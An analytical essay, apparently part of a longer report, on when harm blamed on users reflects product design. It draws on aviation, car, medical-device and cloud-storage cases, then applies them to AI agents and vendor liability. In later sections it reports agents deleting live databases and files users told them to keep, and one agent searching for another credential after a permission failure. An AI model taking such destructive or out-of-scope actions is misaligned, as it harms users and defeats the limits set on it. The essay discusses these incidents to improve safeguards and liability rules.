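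In 1947, Fitts and Jones looked for patterns in 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, using interviews and written reports. *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947), a companion study of 270 errors in reading instruments, used only anonymous accounts from the pilot who had made the error or an eyewitness, so pilots could admit mistakes without risking their careers. Misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet made up 13 percent of the accounts, and experienced pilots made errors too. Individual carelessness is a poor explanation when many trained people make the same mistake in the same way.

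A newspaper article, apparently about the study of controls, reported that half the errors were uses of the wrong control. One error in eight was confusing the flap control with the wheel control. The headline was *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, although the article explained that these two controls were close together in most aircraft and sometimes had the same shape.

Pilots chose which errors to describe, so the accounts could not show how often each mistake happened or whether a new design would prevent it. Experiments in Fitts's volume gave better evidence. William Jenkins had 40 blindfolded pilots feel a knob for one second and find it again among 25 different shapes. They chose wrongly 12 percent of the time with bare hands and 19 percent in flying gloves. Pilots with over 1,100 flying hours did no better than those with under 900. In a second experiment, Jenkins found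 eight shapes that nobody confused with one another.

Joseph Weitz tested what happens when someone moves to an aircraft with a different layout. People learned which of four levers to pull in response to lights, and then Weitz moved the levers. When each lever had its own shape and colour, people then averaged 314 correct responses, compared with 338 for a group whose levers had stayed in place. That difference could have been due to chance. When the handles were identical, moving them reduced correct responses much more. Fitts concluded that minor design changes often improved performance more than months of intensive training.

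Manufacturers nevertheless kept building aircraft with confusing controls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, reviewed inadvertent landing gear retractions between 1975 and 1978. *Design-Induced Landing Gear Retraction Accidents* reports that Beech Bonanza and Baron types had most of these accidents, though they made up only a quarter of the fleet of comparable light aircraft. In a 1980 letter, the NTSB listed four design problems, including an unguarded gear control and knobs that pilots could not easily tell apart by feel. It recommended inexpensive repairs.

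Five years later, a pilot in a Beech twin reached for the flap switch during a flight test and raised the landing gear instead. The NTSB recorded the cause as inadvertent retraction by the pilot in command. In 1995, half a century after Chapanis devised a cheap repair to prevent this mistake, AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, found that Beech Baron pilots were nearly five times as likely as pilots of comparable aircraft to have trouble raising or lowering the gear at the right time. That figure includes pilots who forgot to lower the wheels, which a different knob would not prevent. AOPA blamed both training and design.

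### Drivers and cars

Before 1966, American road safety campaigns focused on drivers. Car makers and safety organisations called for better driver education and stricter policing, and a popular joke blamed crashes on "the nut behind the wheel". Crashes often did begin with a driver who was speeding, had been drinking or wasn't paying attention.

William Haddon, a doctor who studied crashes the way epidemiologists study disease, argued that preventing crashes and preventing injuries were separate tasks. A driver's mistake may start a crash, but people are hurt because their bodies absorb too much energy, for instance when the steering column hits the driver's chest. A better column protects the driver whoever caused the crash. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader accused car makers of neglecting dangers they knew about. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate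 him, and the scandal helped to pass a 1966 law that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. Haddon became the first head of the agency responsible. By 1968, new cars had to have seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns.

According to official figures, there were about 24 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921, about 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2014. The rate fell by a little over 3 percent a year on average both before and after the 1966 law. Roads and emergency medicine also improved, and states later cracked down on drunk driving, so we can't tell from the overall trend how much the redesign of cars contributed.

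Comparisons between cars with and without a safety feature are more informative. In 2015, Charles Kahane, a government statistician, used such comparisons to estimate that vehicle safety technology had saved more than 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for over half of these. Because a belt works only if somebody wears it, much of the benefit came from changing both the car and drivers' behavior.

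A later statistic drew attention back to the driver. Over two and a half years, investigators for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collected details of 5,470 crashes and assigned each crash one "critical reason". *Traffic Safety Facts 2015* (2015) attributed the critical reason to the driver in 94 percent of crashes and to a failed or worn vehicle part in about 2 percent.

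The critical reason is often just the last failure before the crash. NHTSA warned that it was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause", in a passage that Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) quotes at length. Stanford CIS (2013), a research centre on internet law, discussed an earlier report whose totals came to 93 percent, and noted that several NHTSA officials deliberately avoided mentioning causation. But as Visual Expert points out, NHTSA told the public on its own website that 94 percent of serious crashes "are due to human error". It used the figure there to promote automated vehicles. The transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, also cited it on television in 2018.

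The 94 percent figure does not show what caused the injuries, which was Haddon's question. A rigid steering column does not start a crash, so it could never be the critical reason, however many drivers it killed. Looking only for the last failure would also give odd results for AI agents. Investigators would blame the agent for a deletion it made unasked, but blame the user for the same deletion if the user had carelessly approved it a second earlier.

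### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from public documents.

Operator error was only one of the wrong or incomplete explanations, and at first AECL would not accept that an overdose had happened. After the first accident, in Georgia, a hospital physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers said it could not. In December 1985, a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening on her hip. AECL told the hospital that neither a malfunction nor operator error could have caused the injury,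 and that it knew of no similar cases. But AECL had already modified the Yakima machine after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. Leveson and Turner found that nobody acknowledged the Yakima malfunction until after people understood the later accidents.

The accident that led to an explanation did begin with an operator's mistake. In March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she needed "e" for electrons. She corrected it, and the screen showed the right setting. But part of the program did not register corrections made within about eight seconds, and the machine could fire a highly concentrated beam. It then displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. Operators saw error messages so often that they had learned to continue past them.

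Three weeks later, the same thing happened to another patient at the clinic. The clinic's physicist and the operator then repeated her keystrokes until they could produce the malfunction at will. Fast typing triggered the fault, so an experienced operator was more likely to set it off than a slow beginner, and more practice would have increased the danger.

AECL first told hospitals to remove the key that let operators move the cursor back up the screen, and to put tape over the contact underneath. This might have prevented the Tyler accidents, but it restricted operators and left the fault in the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, objected that AECL had not properly explained the danger, and required a fuller plan. In January 1987, a different software error caused another overdose at Yakima. The final plan, that summer, added hardware safeguards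 that did not depend on the software.

The Therac-20, an older model, had the same software fault as the Therac-25. Operators could trigger it by correcting their entries quickly, but separate protective circuits stopped the beam. When students at one university triggered the fault, the machine blew fuses and nobody was overdosed. AECL left such circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. Yet its first safety analysis did not cover software, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, and when problems began, investigators looked only at the hardware.

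About two years passed between the first overdose and the final plan. Leveson and Turner, writing in 1993, knew of no overdoses after January 1987. That is encouraging, since there had been six in 20 months, but hospitals had only 11 of the machines, and the machines were out of routine use for part of the time. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, so little is known about how AECL developed and checked the software.

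### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers fluids such as drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a set rate, which a nurse or another trained user usually enters on a keypad. If the patient receives ten times the intended dose, the obvious explanation is that somebody typed the wrong number.

The FDA received about 56,000 reports of harm or other problems involving infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) reported more than 500 deaths among them. A report doesn't prove that the pump caused the harm, and many of these patients were very ill. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) acknowledged that some events might be user error, but concluded that many involved faults in design or engineering, which could do harm directly or "contribute to user error".

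Its examples include both kinds. On one pump, the software occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two zeros, so a nurse who correctly entered 10 could have set the pump to 100. On other pumps, the screen did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A nurse who entered 154 pounds as 154 kilograms would have made a real mistake, and a weight-based dose would have been 2.2 times the intended amount. A clearly labelled field would have made that mistake much less likely.

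No single hospital could easily have seen this pattern. American hospitals had over two million pumps in 2006, so the reports amount to roughly one a year for every 180 pumps. Hospitals would have seen even fewer, because some reports concerned pumps in people's homes. The FDA had been dealing with failures one at a time. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in those five years, 14 of them in the most serious class, and similar problems kept appearing in different companies' pumps.

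In April 2010 the FDA proposed requiring manufacturers to submit more design information before selling an infusion pump and to test the pump in the setting where people would use it. It also offered to examine the pumps' software for errors and advised users on how to reduce the risk. In a later account, *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the FDA said it had successfully carried out these actions, but this does not establish that fewer patients were harmed. A count of reports alone would not be enough to show a change in harm, because hospitals might report more problems once the FDA had asked them to.

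### What exposed the design faults

In each case, somebody found a comparison that separated the design from the person using it.

| Case | Revealing comparison | Who could require a change |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime aircraft | C-47 crews did not confuse the controls | The air force, for its own aircraft |
| Cars | Similar crashes did less harm in better-protected cars | The federal government, from 1966 |
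| Therac-25 | The Therac-20 had the same software fault but blocked the overdose | The FDA |
| Infusion pumps | Similar faults appeared across manufacturers and hospitals | The FDA |

Most of these comparisons needed information from more than one place. Therac-25 hospitals lacked it because each dealt separately with AECL, which was slow to tell them about problems at the others. Pilots' accounts became useful when Fitts and Jones combined hundreds of them. Public databases of agent accidents draw mainly on the press, so they miss cases in which a user cancelled a deletion just in time. Users also have a good reason to keep quiet if they expect the reception that the developer who lost 48,000 files got on Reddit. Anonymous reporting would protect them from that, but it would also make their accounts harder to check.

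The people who found the faults had usually not designed the product. Chapanis was a psychologist, and the physicist in Tyler worked for a clinic that had bought the machine. But outsiders need access to the product as well as independence from its maker. The physicist could repeat the operator's keystrokes on the actual machine, whereas Crane could not replay the deletion at PocketOS.

Investigators who identified a design fault could not always make the manufacturer fix it. The NTSB correctly described the problem with Beech cockpits in 1980, but it can only make recommendations, whereas the FDA could require changes to the Therac-25. In most accidental deletions by AI agents, the person who discovers the fault can only report it to the vendor and hope for a repair.

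### How far the comparison with agents holds

The older cases are most relevant to the parts of an agent that users operate themselves. Railway's page for creating tokens was confusing in much the same way as two identical levers side by side. An approval request that shows an unfamiliar line of code, like the error message "Malfunction 54", gives the user little help in deciding what to do. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the wartime questions to other machines and found that people made very similar control errors with cars and computers. Vendors could collect examples of mistakes with permissions and approvals in the same way.

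Model behaviour is a different problem because an agent chooses its own actions. A B-17 pilot who raised the wheels had moved the wrong lever himself. An agent that deletes files its user told it to leave alone is more like the pump that turned one zero into two, because the user gave the right instruction and the product did something else. User error is therefore a weaker explanation for the deletion than it was for the pilot's mistake.

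Vendors have a stronger case when instructions are open-ended. A pilot who wants to raise the flaps has one correct lever to pull, but a user can ask an agent to "clean up the server", a request that might leave even a careful colleague unsure what to keep. The user's wording may then be at fault. But if thousands of people write such requests, the vendor should expect them, just as a pump maker should expect some nurses to think in pounds. The agent could ask which files matter before deleting any.

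Randomness in agents' behaviour also makes their faults harder to find. The Therac-25 overdoses looked random until the physicist discovered the timing that triggered them and could reproduce the malfunction at will. An agent may never become that predictable. To be about 95 percent confident that an agent makes a harmful deletion in fewer than one task in 1,000, somebody would need to observe about 3,000 similar tasks without one. That would take 300 working days for a customer who gives the agent ten tasks a day. A vendor with 10,000 such customers could collect the same evidence in less than an hour if it could reliably recognise harmful deletions.

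The vendor would probably have replaced the model before the customer finished counting. Frequent releases can get a repair to everyone far faster than Beech owners could have refitted their cockpits, but a new release can also make things worse, as Opus 4.8 did in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise. Pilots' reports from 1947 were still useful years later because a gear lever keeps its shape until somebody changes it. Reports about an agent go out of date much sooner, unless the vendor records which model was running and tests each new one on the situations in which earlier models failed.

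## Past cases in which users did err and the product was changed anyway

When investigators check a claim of user error, they sometimes find that the user really did press the wrong pedal, leave private records open to the public or stop watching the road. Even then, the maker may be able to prevent the next accident more easily than its customers can. Audi, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla all changed their products after customers made mistakes like these, with quite different results.

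### The Audi 5000

In the 1980s, drivers of the Audi 5000 reported that the car accelerated at full power when they shifted out of Park, and that the brakes did not work. NHTSA received 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 of these cars, compared with 28 per 100,000 for all makes, according to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*. Volkswagen, which imported Audis, tried two mechanical repairs. In 1982 it reshaped the accelerator pedal so that the floor mat could not catch it. In 1983 it raised the brake pedal above the accelerator, but the complaint rate stayed high.

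NHTSA commissioned a study of the Audi and then a broader one covering ten models. In the second, *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, Pollard and Sussman (1989) looked for any fault that could match the drivers' accounts. For those accounts to be right, the engine would have had to go to full power just as the brakes failed, and both faults would then have had to disappear without trace. They found no way for brakes to fail completely and then recover. Only an open throttle could produce full power, and only the driver's foot or the cruise control could open it all the way. Where there was no sign of a stuck throttle or a cruise control fault, they thought it "inescapable" that the driver had pressed the accelerator, either instead of the brake or along with it.

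The drivers may have believed what they said. Someone who thinks their foot is on the brake will push harder as the car speeds up, and an accelerator pressed to the floor feels firm, much like a brake pedal.

The study also found that the cars' design made this mistake more likely. All the high-complaint models it measured had pedals that were easy to confuse. Some Audis also had a faulty idle control that could make the car jerk forward for up to two seconds. These surges were far too weak to explain the crashes, but they could startle a driver into pressing the wrong pedal. When NHTSA's test centre deliberately produced such surges in an Audi, one of 32 ordinary drivers hit the accelerator. In a similar test of 130 drivers for *Road & Track*, it happened twice. Few drivers made the mistake in these tests, but the owners of a popular car have many chances to make it.

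### The shift lock

In August 1986, without waiting for the study, Audi began fitting a lock that kept the car in Park unless the driver was pressing the brake. In January 1987 it agreed to a formal recall of the 1978–1986 models. With the lock, a driver whose foot is on the wrong pedal cannot shift out of Park, so the car does not move.

Wolfgang Reinhart of NHTSA measured the effect in a paper for *The Fourteenth International Technical Conference on Enhanced Safety of Vehicles* (1994).

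| Comparison | Without the lock | With the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Audi 5000, relative accident rate | 2.8 | 1 |
| All 1989 models, reported accidents per 100,000 cars | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| All 1992 models, reported accidents per 100,000 cars | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 1991 and 1992 models, share of accidents that began on shifting out of Park | 70% | 20% |

The Audi figure implies that the lock prevented nearly two-thirds of the accidents. It comes from a questionnaire that NHTSA sent to about 100,000 owners. NHTSA compared their answers with the date on which each car got its lock. Pollard and Sussman had found a similar drop of about 60 percent in complaints. Audi was also repairing the idle control in 1987, which complicates the comparison, but accidents had already fallen by the time those repairs began. The figures for all models are weaker evidence, because the cars with locks also differed in other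 ways from those without. The last row is more persuasive, because the lock works only when the driver shifts out of Park, and accidents that began at that moment made up a much smaller share of the total in cars with the lock.

The lock does not repair the engine or the brakes. If drivers had been pressing the brake all along and it had failed, making them press it before shifting should have changed little. So the lock's success is also evidence that the drivers had made a mistake. Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, still argues that the finding is wrong, but anyone who rejects it has to explain why the lock worked so well.

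Pollard and Sussman saw no safety drawback to the lock, whereas moving the pedals further apart might have made drivers slightly slower to brake. They also pointed out that the lock would keep unattended children from shifting a car out of Park, which is why Congress eventually made it compulsory for new cars from September 2010. An association of international car makers asked for an override because a flat battery could leave the lever stuck in some cars, and it warned of a consumer backlash. NHTSA refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2010), partly because the association had supplied no data on how many cars had this problem.

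### What the mechanical story cost Audi

In November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on the Audi called "Out of Control". By the end of that year, Audi had sold 56,009 cars in the US, down 17.3 percent from the same period of 1985, and some dealers were paying about half the earlier trade-in price for a year-old 5000 (Los Angeles Times, 1986). *Measuring Image Spillovers in Umbrella-Branded Products* (Sullivan, 1990) found that the 5000's troubles had also reduced demand for other Audi models, which nobody had accused of a fault. In August 1988, The Christian Science Monitor's *Audi is looking to two new models to halt sales slide* called the company's long-term survival prospects "questionable at best". From 1991 to 1995 Audi sold about 14,000 cars a year in the US, less than a fifth of its 1985 peak, though by then it also faced competition from new Japanese luxury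 brands.

The publicity probably inflated the complaint figures as well. Complaints about the Audi peaked when network television was discussing the problem. Pollard and Sussman suggested that the coverage led drivers who would otherwise have recognised their own mistake to blame the car.

Audi was largely right that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, and it said so in its advertisements, but the customers did not come back. Hely (1989), in *Audi Runaway Problem*, treated the advertisements as an attempt to avoid responsibility. AI vendors have a similar and legitimate interest in correcting false stories about a "rogue" model, since such stories can ruin a product and send engineers looking for faults that do not exist. Unlike the shift lock, however, Audi's advertisements could not stop drivers from pressing the wrong pedal.

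### Storage that customers left open

The closest parallel in software is cloud storage. Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets, which customers can make private or public. Under what cloud companies call "shared responsibility", the company protects the underlying systems and the customer is responsible for settings, including whether a bucket is public. Many customers mistakenly made their buckets public, and strangers found the files in them.

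*Stratosphere* (2023), a study of publicly reachable cloud storage, found that 13 percent of the public Amazon buckets whose permission lists were visible let anyone add or delete files. Vulnerable Amazon buckets became more common over time, except for a dip in 2017 and 2018. The dip coincided with a new Amazon service for detecting exposed data and a series of posts about S3 security on Amazon's blog, so warnings may have helped for a while.

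In April 2023 Amazon changed the default settings for new S3 buckets. Buckets "have always been private by default", according to AWS's *Heads-Up*, but before the change a customer could make one public with a single careless setting. Now a new bucket comes with a block on public access, which somebody with the right permission must remove before the bucket can be opened. Buckets created through Amazon's website had already had this default since 2018 (AWS's *Advanced Notice*, 2022). The new policy extended it to buckets that programs create, and left existing buckets as they were. By 28 April it applied in every region (AWS, 2023).

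Amazon's change had little measured effect on exposure. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), based on the company's own customers, found that 1.5 percent of S3 buckets were public in 2023 and 1.48 percent in 2024. The share covered by a block on public access rose from 73 to 79 percent over the same period. Microsoft made a similar change to its Azure storage in November 2023, and the public share there fell from 5 to 2.6 percent. Datadog sees this as a sign that secure defaults are "extremely powerful", a conclusion that the Azure figures support better than Amazon's do.

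Amazon's figure barely moved, possibly because old buckets kept their old settings and many new ones already had the block. Many public buckets are also public on purpose, because they hold things like images for a website. CIO Dive reports that in scans by the security company Tenable in late 2024 and early 2025, nearly one in ten public storage buckets contained sensitive data. The default could prevent many dangerous exposures and hardly change the overall figure. Showing that would require a count of accidentally exposed buckets before and after April 2023, but Datadog's percentages do not separate accidents from deliberate choices.

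The use of such blocks was also levelling off by 2025, according to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025). This is what one would expect if new customers get the safe setting automatically and few existing customers change their old setting.

### "By design" at Microsoft

Microsoft's Power Apps lets people with little programming experience build websites that collect and display data. In May 2021 an analyst at UpGuard, a security company, found one of these sites showing personal information to anyone who asked for it. UpGuard then found many more. *By Design* (UpGuard, 2021) reports that 38 million records were exposed and that the company notified 47 organisations, including American Airlines, Ford, the state of Indiana and New York City's schools.

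The customers had made a mistake. A developer who turned on a certain data feed also had to turn on "table permissions" for the list it drew from, or the list became public. Microsoft warned about this in its documentation. Indiana's health department later signed a statement confirming that it had misconfigured its site. UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June. Microsoft closed the case five days later, having "determined that this behavior is considered to be by design".

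That was accurate, but the design made the mistake easy. The two settings were on different tabs, as SecurityWeek noted, and the safe option was off by default. Tables had permissions that kept strangers out, but lists ignored them unless the developer turned on the second setting. A developer could therefore protect a table properly and still publish its contents. Several government bodies told UpGuard that their security reviews had missed the problem. Groups inside Microsoft had made the same mistake, exposing 332,000 email addresses and employee IDs connected with its payroll services. Better instructions were therefore unlikely to be enough.

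In early August Microsoft turned table permissions on by default and released a tool for checking existing sites. SiliconANGLE (2021) reports that by 23 August the vast majority of the affected sites UpGuard had found were no longer public, including all those with sensitive information. Much of this was due to UpGuard, which had spent weeks emailing and telephoning the owners. Many closed their sites within days of hearing from it, before the default changed. The new default protected sites built afterwards.

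AI vendors sometimes answer security reports about agents in much the same way. Such a reply can describe the product correctly and still be a poor reason not to change it. UpGuard, quoted in SecurityWeek, said the problem was "a platform issue that requires code changes to the product" and that companies should handle such problems alongside ordinary vulnerabilities.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Tesla told drivers this in its manuals and on the car's screen. Some drivers looked away anyway, and some of them crashed.

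In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US after a long investigation in which NHTSA concluded that the cars' controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing the driver-assistance system. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent warnings, extra attention checks, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had been in further crashes. It also noted that part of the remedy was opt-in and easy for drivers to reverse.

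Crashes continued after the update, so it did not solve the problem, though it may have helped. To find out, researchers would need to know how many miles people drove on Autopilot before and after the update, on comparable roads, and Tesla holds most of that information.

The best-known verdict concerns a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Model S went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned him 67 percent of the fault and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation,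 plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, leaving Tesla to appeal.

The jury therefore found that the driver was mostly at fault and that Tesla should still have done more. Its percentages do not measure how many crashes a different design would have prevented. We also cannot use them to judge whether the update was good enough, because the crash happened four years before the recall.

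Audi's lock works whether or not the driver is paying attention. Tesla's update still relies mainly on the driver, because a warning works only if it gets an inattentive person to pay attention again. A stricter option would be to let Autopilot run only on the kinds of road it was designed for, as the NTSB recommended to car makers in 2017. That would protect inattentive drivers even if they ignored warnings, but on other roads, careful drivers would lose a system they had paid for. Audi's lock, by contrast, only required drivers to do what they should have been doing already.

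### When a default works better than an instruction

Changing a default is most useful when the maker can tell which setting is right for most customers without knowing anything about them. Suppose 1,000 customers each create a database, and 100 of them want it to be public. If new databases are private, those 100 people each spend half an hour making theirs public, a total of 50 hours. If new databases are public, the other 900 have to remember to make theirs private. If 2 percent forget, 18 databases meant to be private are exposed, and hardly anyone would accept that to save 50 hours of work.

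The answer changes if 950 customers want a public database. A private default would then take up 475 hours of their time and protect the other 50, of whom one, on average, would have forgotten to block public access. Customers would also get used to removing the block without thinking, as they do with approval requests that appear too often, and the one who should have kept it might remove it too.

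Defaults also help when users can't tell they have made a mistake. The wrong pedal felt like the right one, and a Power Apps site worked normally while it was exposing its data. People have little reason to check their settings when nothing seems wrong. Telling them to check makes more sense when the right choice depends on something only they know, such as which of two old folders still matters.

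People often leave a setting alone even when changing it would disrupt nothing. Amazon has a safer version of the service that supplies credentials to its rented servers. In 2024 Datadog found that 32 percent of servers required the safer version, although 70 percent had used only that version for two weeks and could have required it without disruption. Among servers started in the previous two weeks, 42 percent required it, compared with 10 percent of those more than a year old. Better defaults for new servers explain part of this gap, though growing awareness of the problem would have had a similar effect.

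Blaming users also preserves bad defaults. Microsoft's Azure creates its AI services with long-lived access keys already in place. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97 percent of organisations using these services had left that setting unchanged. At Amazon, whose equivalent service also offers such keys, only 17 percent of organisations used them. The two figures measure slightly different things, because a key can exist without anyone using it, but an agent or a thief can still find an unused key.

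### Safer defaults for agents

The deletions at PocketOS and SaaStr suggest three defaults that would protect people who never read the documentation: separate access to test and live systems, reversible deletions, and credentials that each permit only one task.

Replit began separating development and production databases automatically after its agent deleted Lemkin's data, so an agent testing a change can damage only the test copy. The separation also has to cover credentials, which it did not at PocketOS. Full separation makes some work harder, because problems that appear only with real data are difficult to reproduce in a copy, and an agent without live access cannot repair a live service. Kiro was reportedly repairing a live service when it deleted the Cost Explorer environment. A reasonable compromise would be live access granted by a person for one task and expiring after an hour.

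Delayed deletion is the easiest of the three to recommend because it costs less. With a 48-hour delay like Railway's, the host pays for two more days of storage, and a customer who must erase personal data immediately needs a separate way to do it. An agent should not hold a credential that allows this immediate deletion, because if it is trying to free space on a full disk, it will notice that an ordinary deletion has not freed any and may try the permanent kind next. The delay also helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. A company would miss its booking system within minutes, but a lecturer might not open last year's notes for months.

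Narrow credentials are harder to introduce. A host could issue a standard token that works in only one environment, cannot delete anything and expires after a few days, and let customers request broader access when they need it. But agents would fail at more tasks for lack of permission, and after each failure the user would be tempted to create a token with full permissions. The failures would also give agents more occasions to look for another token, as the agent at PocketOS did.

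Old tokens make this worse because a new default doesn't change them, just as Amazon's new default didn't change existing buckets. According to Datadog, the share of Amazon user accounts with access keys more than three years old rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2026. A host that introduced narrow tokens would also need to find the broad ones and set a date for them to stop working. That would break some customers' software, which is probably why companies prefer to change the rules only for new customers.

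### A safer system with the same model

These defaults don't change what the model tends to do. An agent that wrongly deleted a database once in every thousand tasks will still try to just as often, but fewer people will lose anything. That is a very good result for most users, but it also affects the vendor's reasons for improving the model.

In the earlier worked example, an agent caused 100 deletions a year, each costing $50,000, and the vendor could halve the number by spending $1 million on retraining. Suppose delayed deletion now lets customers reverse 95 of the 100 for $500 each. The yearly loss falls from $5 million to about $300,000, and retraining would save only about $150,000 of that. On these figures, the vendor should not retrain the model to prevent deletions, and nobody could fairly call that decision neglect.

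But a model that ignores an instruction not to delete files may also ignore an instruction not to send an email, publish a document or pay an invoice. A hosting company can't delay those actions for 48 hours without making the agent much less useful, and some of them can't be undone. If deletions stop hurting anyone, customers will stop complaining about them, and the vendor will lose an early sign that the model ignores instructions, which is the more dangerous problem. The vendor could still detect it by also recording the deletions that users reverse and the commands that are blocked by tokens with limited permissions.

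## What liability law lets vendors shift to users

Audi and Microsoft could have kept telling customers to be more careful, and an AI vendor can say the same in its contract. Courts generally let a vendor shift financial losses to a business customer, but they protect consumers more, especially in Europe. A contract also cannot bind anyone who never agreed to it, such as the rental firms that relied on PocketOS, though other rules may still leave them without compensation.

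### The airline that blamed its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on which the airline ruled out reductions after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

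Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page, much as a vendor argues that a user should have checked the agent's work. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The description of the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of what the argument implied. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI, quotes a news article that wrongly attributes the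 phrase to the airline.

Moffatt won C$812.02, including interest and fees, but the ruling has little authority. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. The tribunal handles small claims informally, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. A commentary on the lawyer Barry Sookman's blog, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes it as an incremental development of existing law.

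The ruling also leaves open whether a company's terms can protect it from liability. Air Canada relied on its terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers found that it had not proved this defence. An AI vendor would probably submit its terms. And Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot, whereas vendors repeatedly warn users that agents make mistakes.

### An agent with approvals switched off

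Suppose a user reads a warning that an agent can make mistakes, switches off its approval requests, and asks it to tidy a project folder. The agent follows a link in that folder to another folder and deletes files there that cost $50,000 to replace. The user could sue on several grounds in the United States, and switching off approvals would affect each of them differently.

The most general ground for a claim is negligence, or carelessness. Nguyen and colleagues write that a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and broke it, that this caused the damage, that the connection was close enough to count legally, and that there was a loss. A vendor that had received 20 reports of agents following links and done nothing would look careless. The user's choice wouldn't defeat the claim by itself, because two careless people can cause the same damage. But the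 user would have to find out what the vendor knew, and most of that information is in the vendor's files.

A design defect claim concerns the product rather than the vendor's conduct. The test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A harness that refused to delete anything outside the chosen folder would be a strong example of such a design, because it would cost little and leave the automatic mode useful.

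A defect in the model would be harder to prove, because the user would have to show that different training was possible and would not have made the agent much worse at its job. Comparisons between models, such as Anthropic's sandbox tests, would help the user. The vendor could reply that the safest model did not exist when it sold the agent. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. People who tell an agent to tidy one folder probably expect it to leave others alone, even if it no longer asks before acting.

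A vendor can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger that it should have known about and users would not recognise. Users cannot learn from "AI can make mistakes" that the agent might follow a link out of the folder. But the user usually has to show that a better warning would have changed what they did, which is difficult if they ignored all the other warnings.

Makers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, meaning wrong use that they should expect, which limits a vendor's defense that the user misused the product. Switching off approvals is hardly misuse, since the vendor provided that setting. A vendor could more easily call it unforeseeable if a user ran a chemical plant with a coding agent against clear instructions.

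Even if the user wins on one of these grounds, their own carelessness can reduce the compensation. The effect depends on the state's rule for dividing fault. The table shows what the vendor would owe for the $50,000 loss, before any limit in its contract.

| Rule | User 30% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| Comparative negligence, barred at 50% fault | $35,000 | Nothing |
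| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing |

Under contributory negligence, which only a few states keep, a user who is 1 percent at fault gets nothing. If the user lost $50,000, persuading a jury that the user was only 1 percent at fault would save the vendor the full $50,000 in those states, compared with $500 in a state that reduces damages by the user's share of fault.

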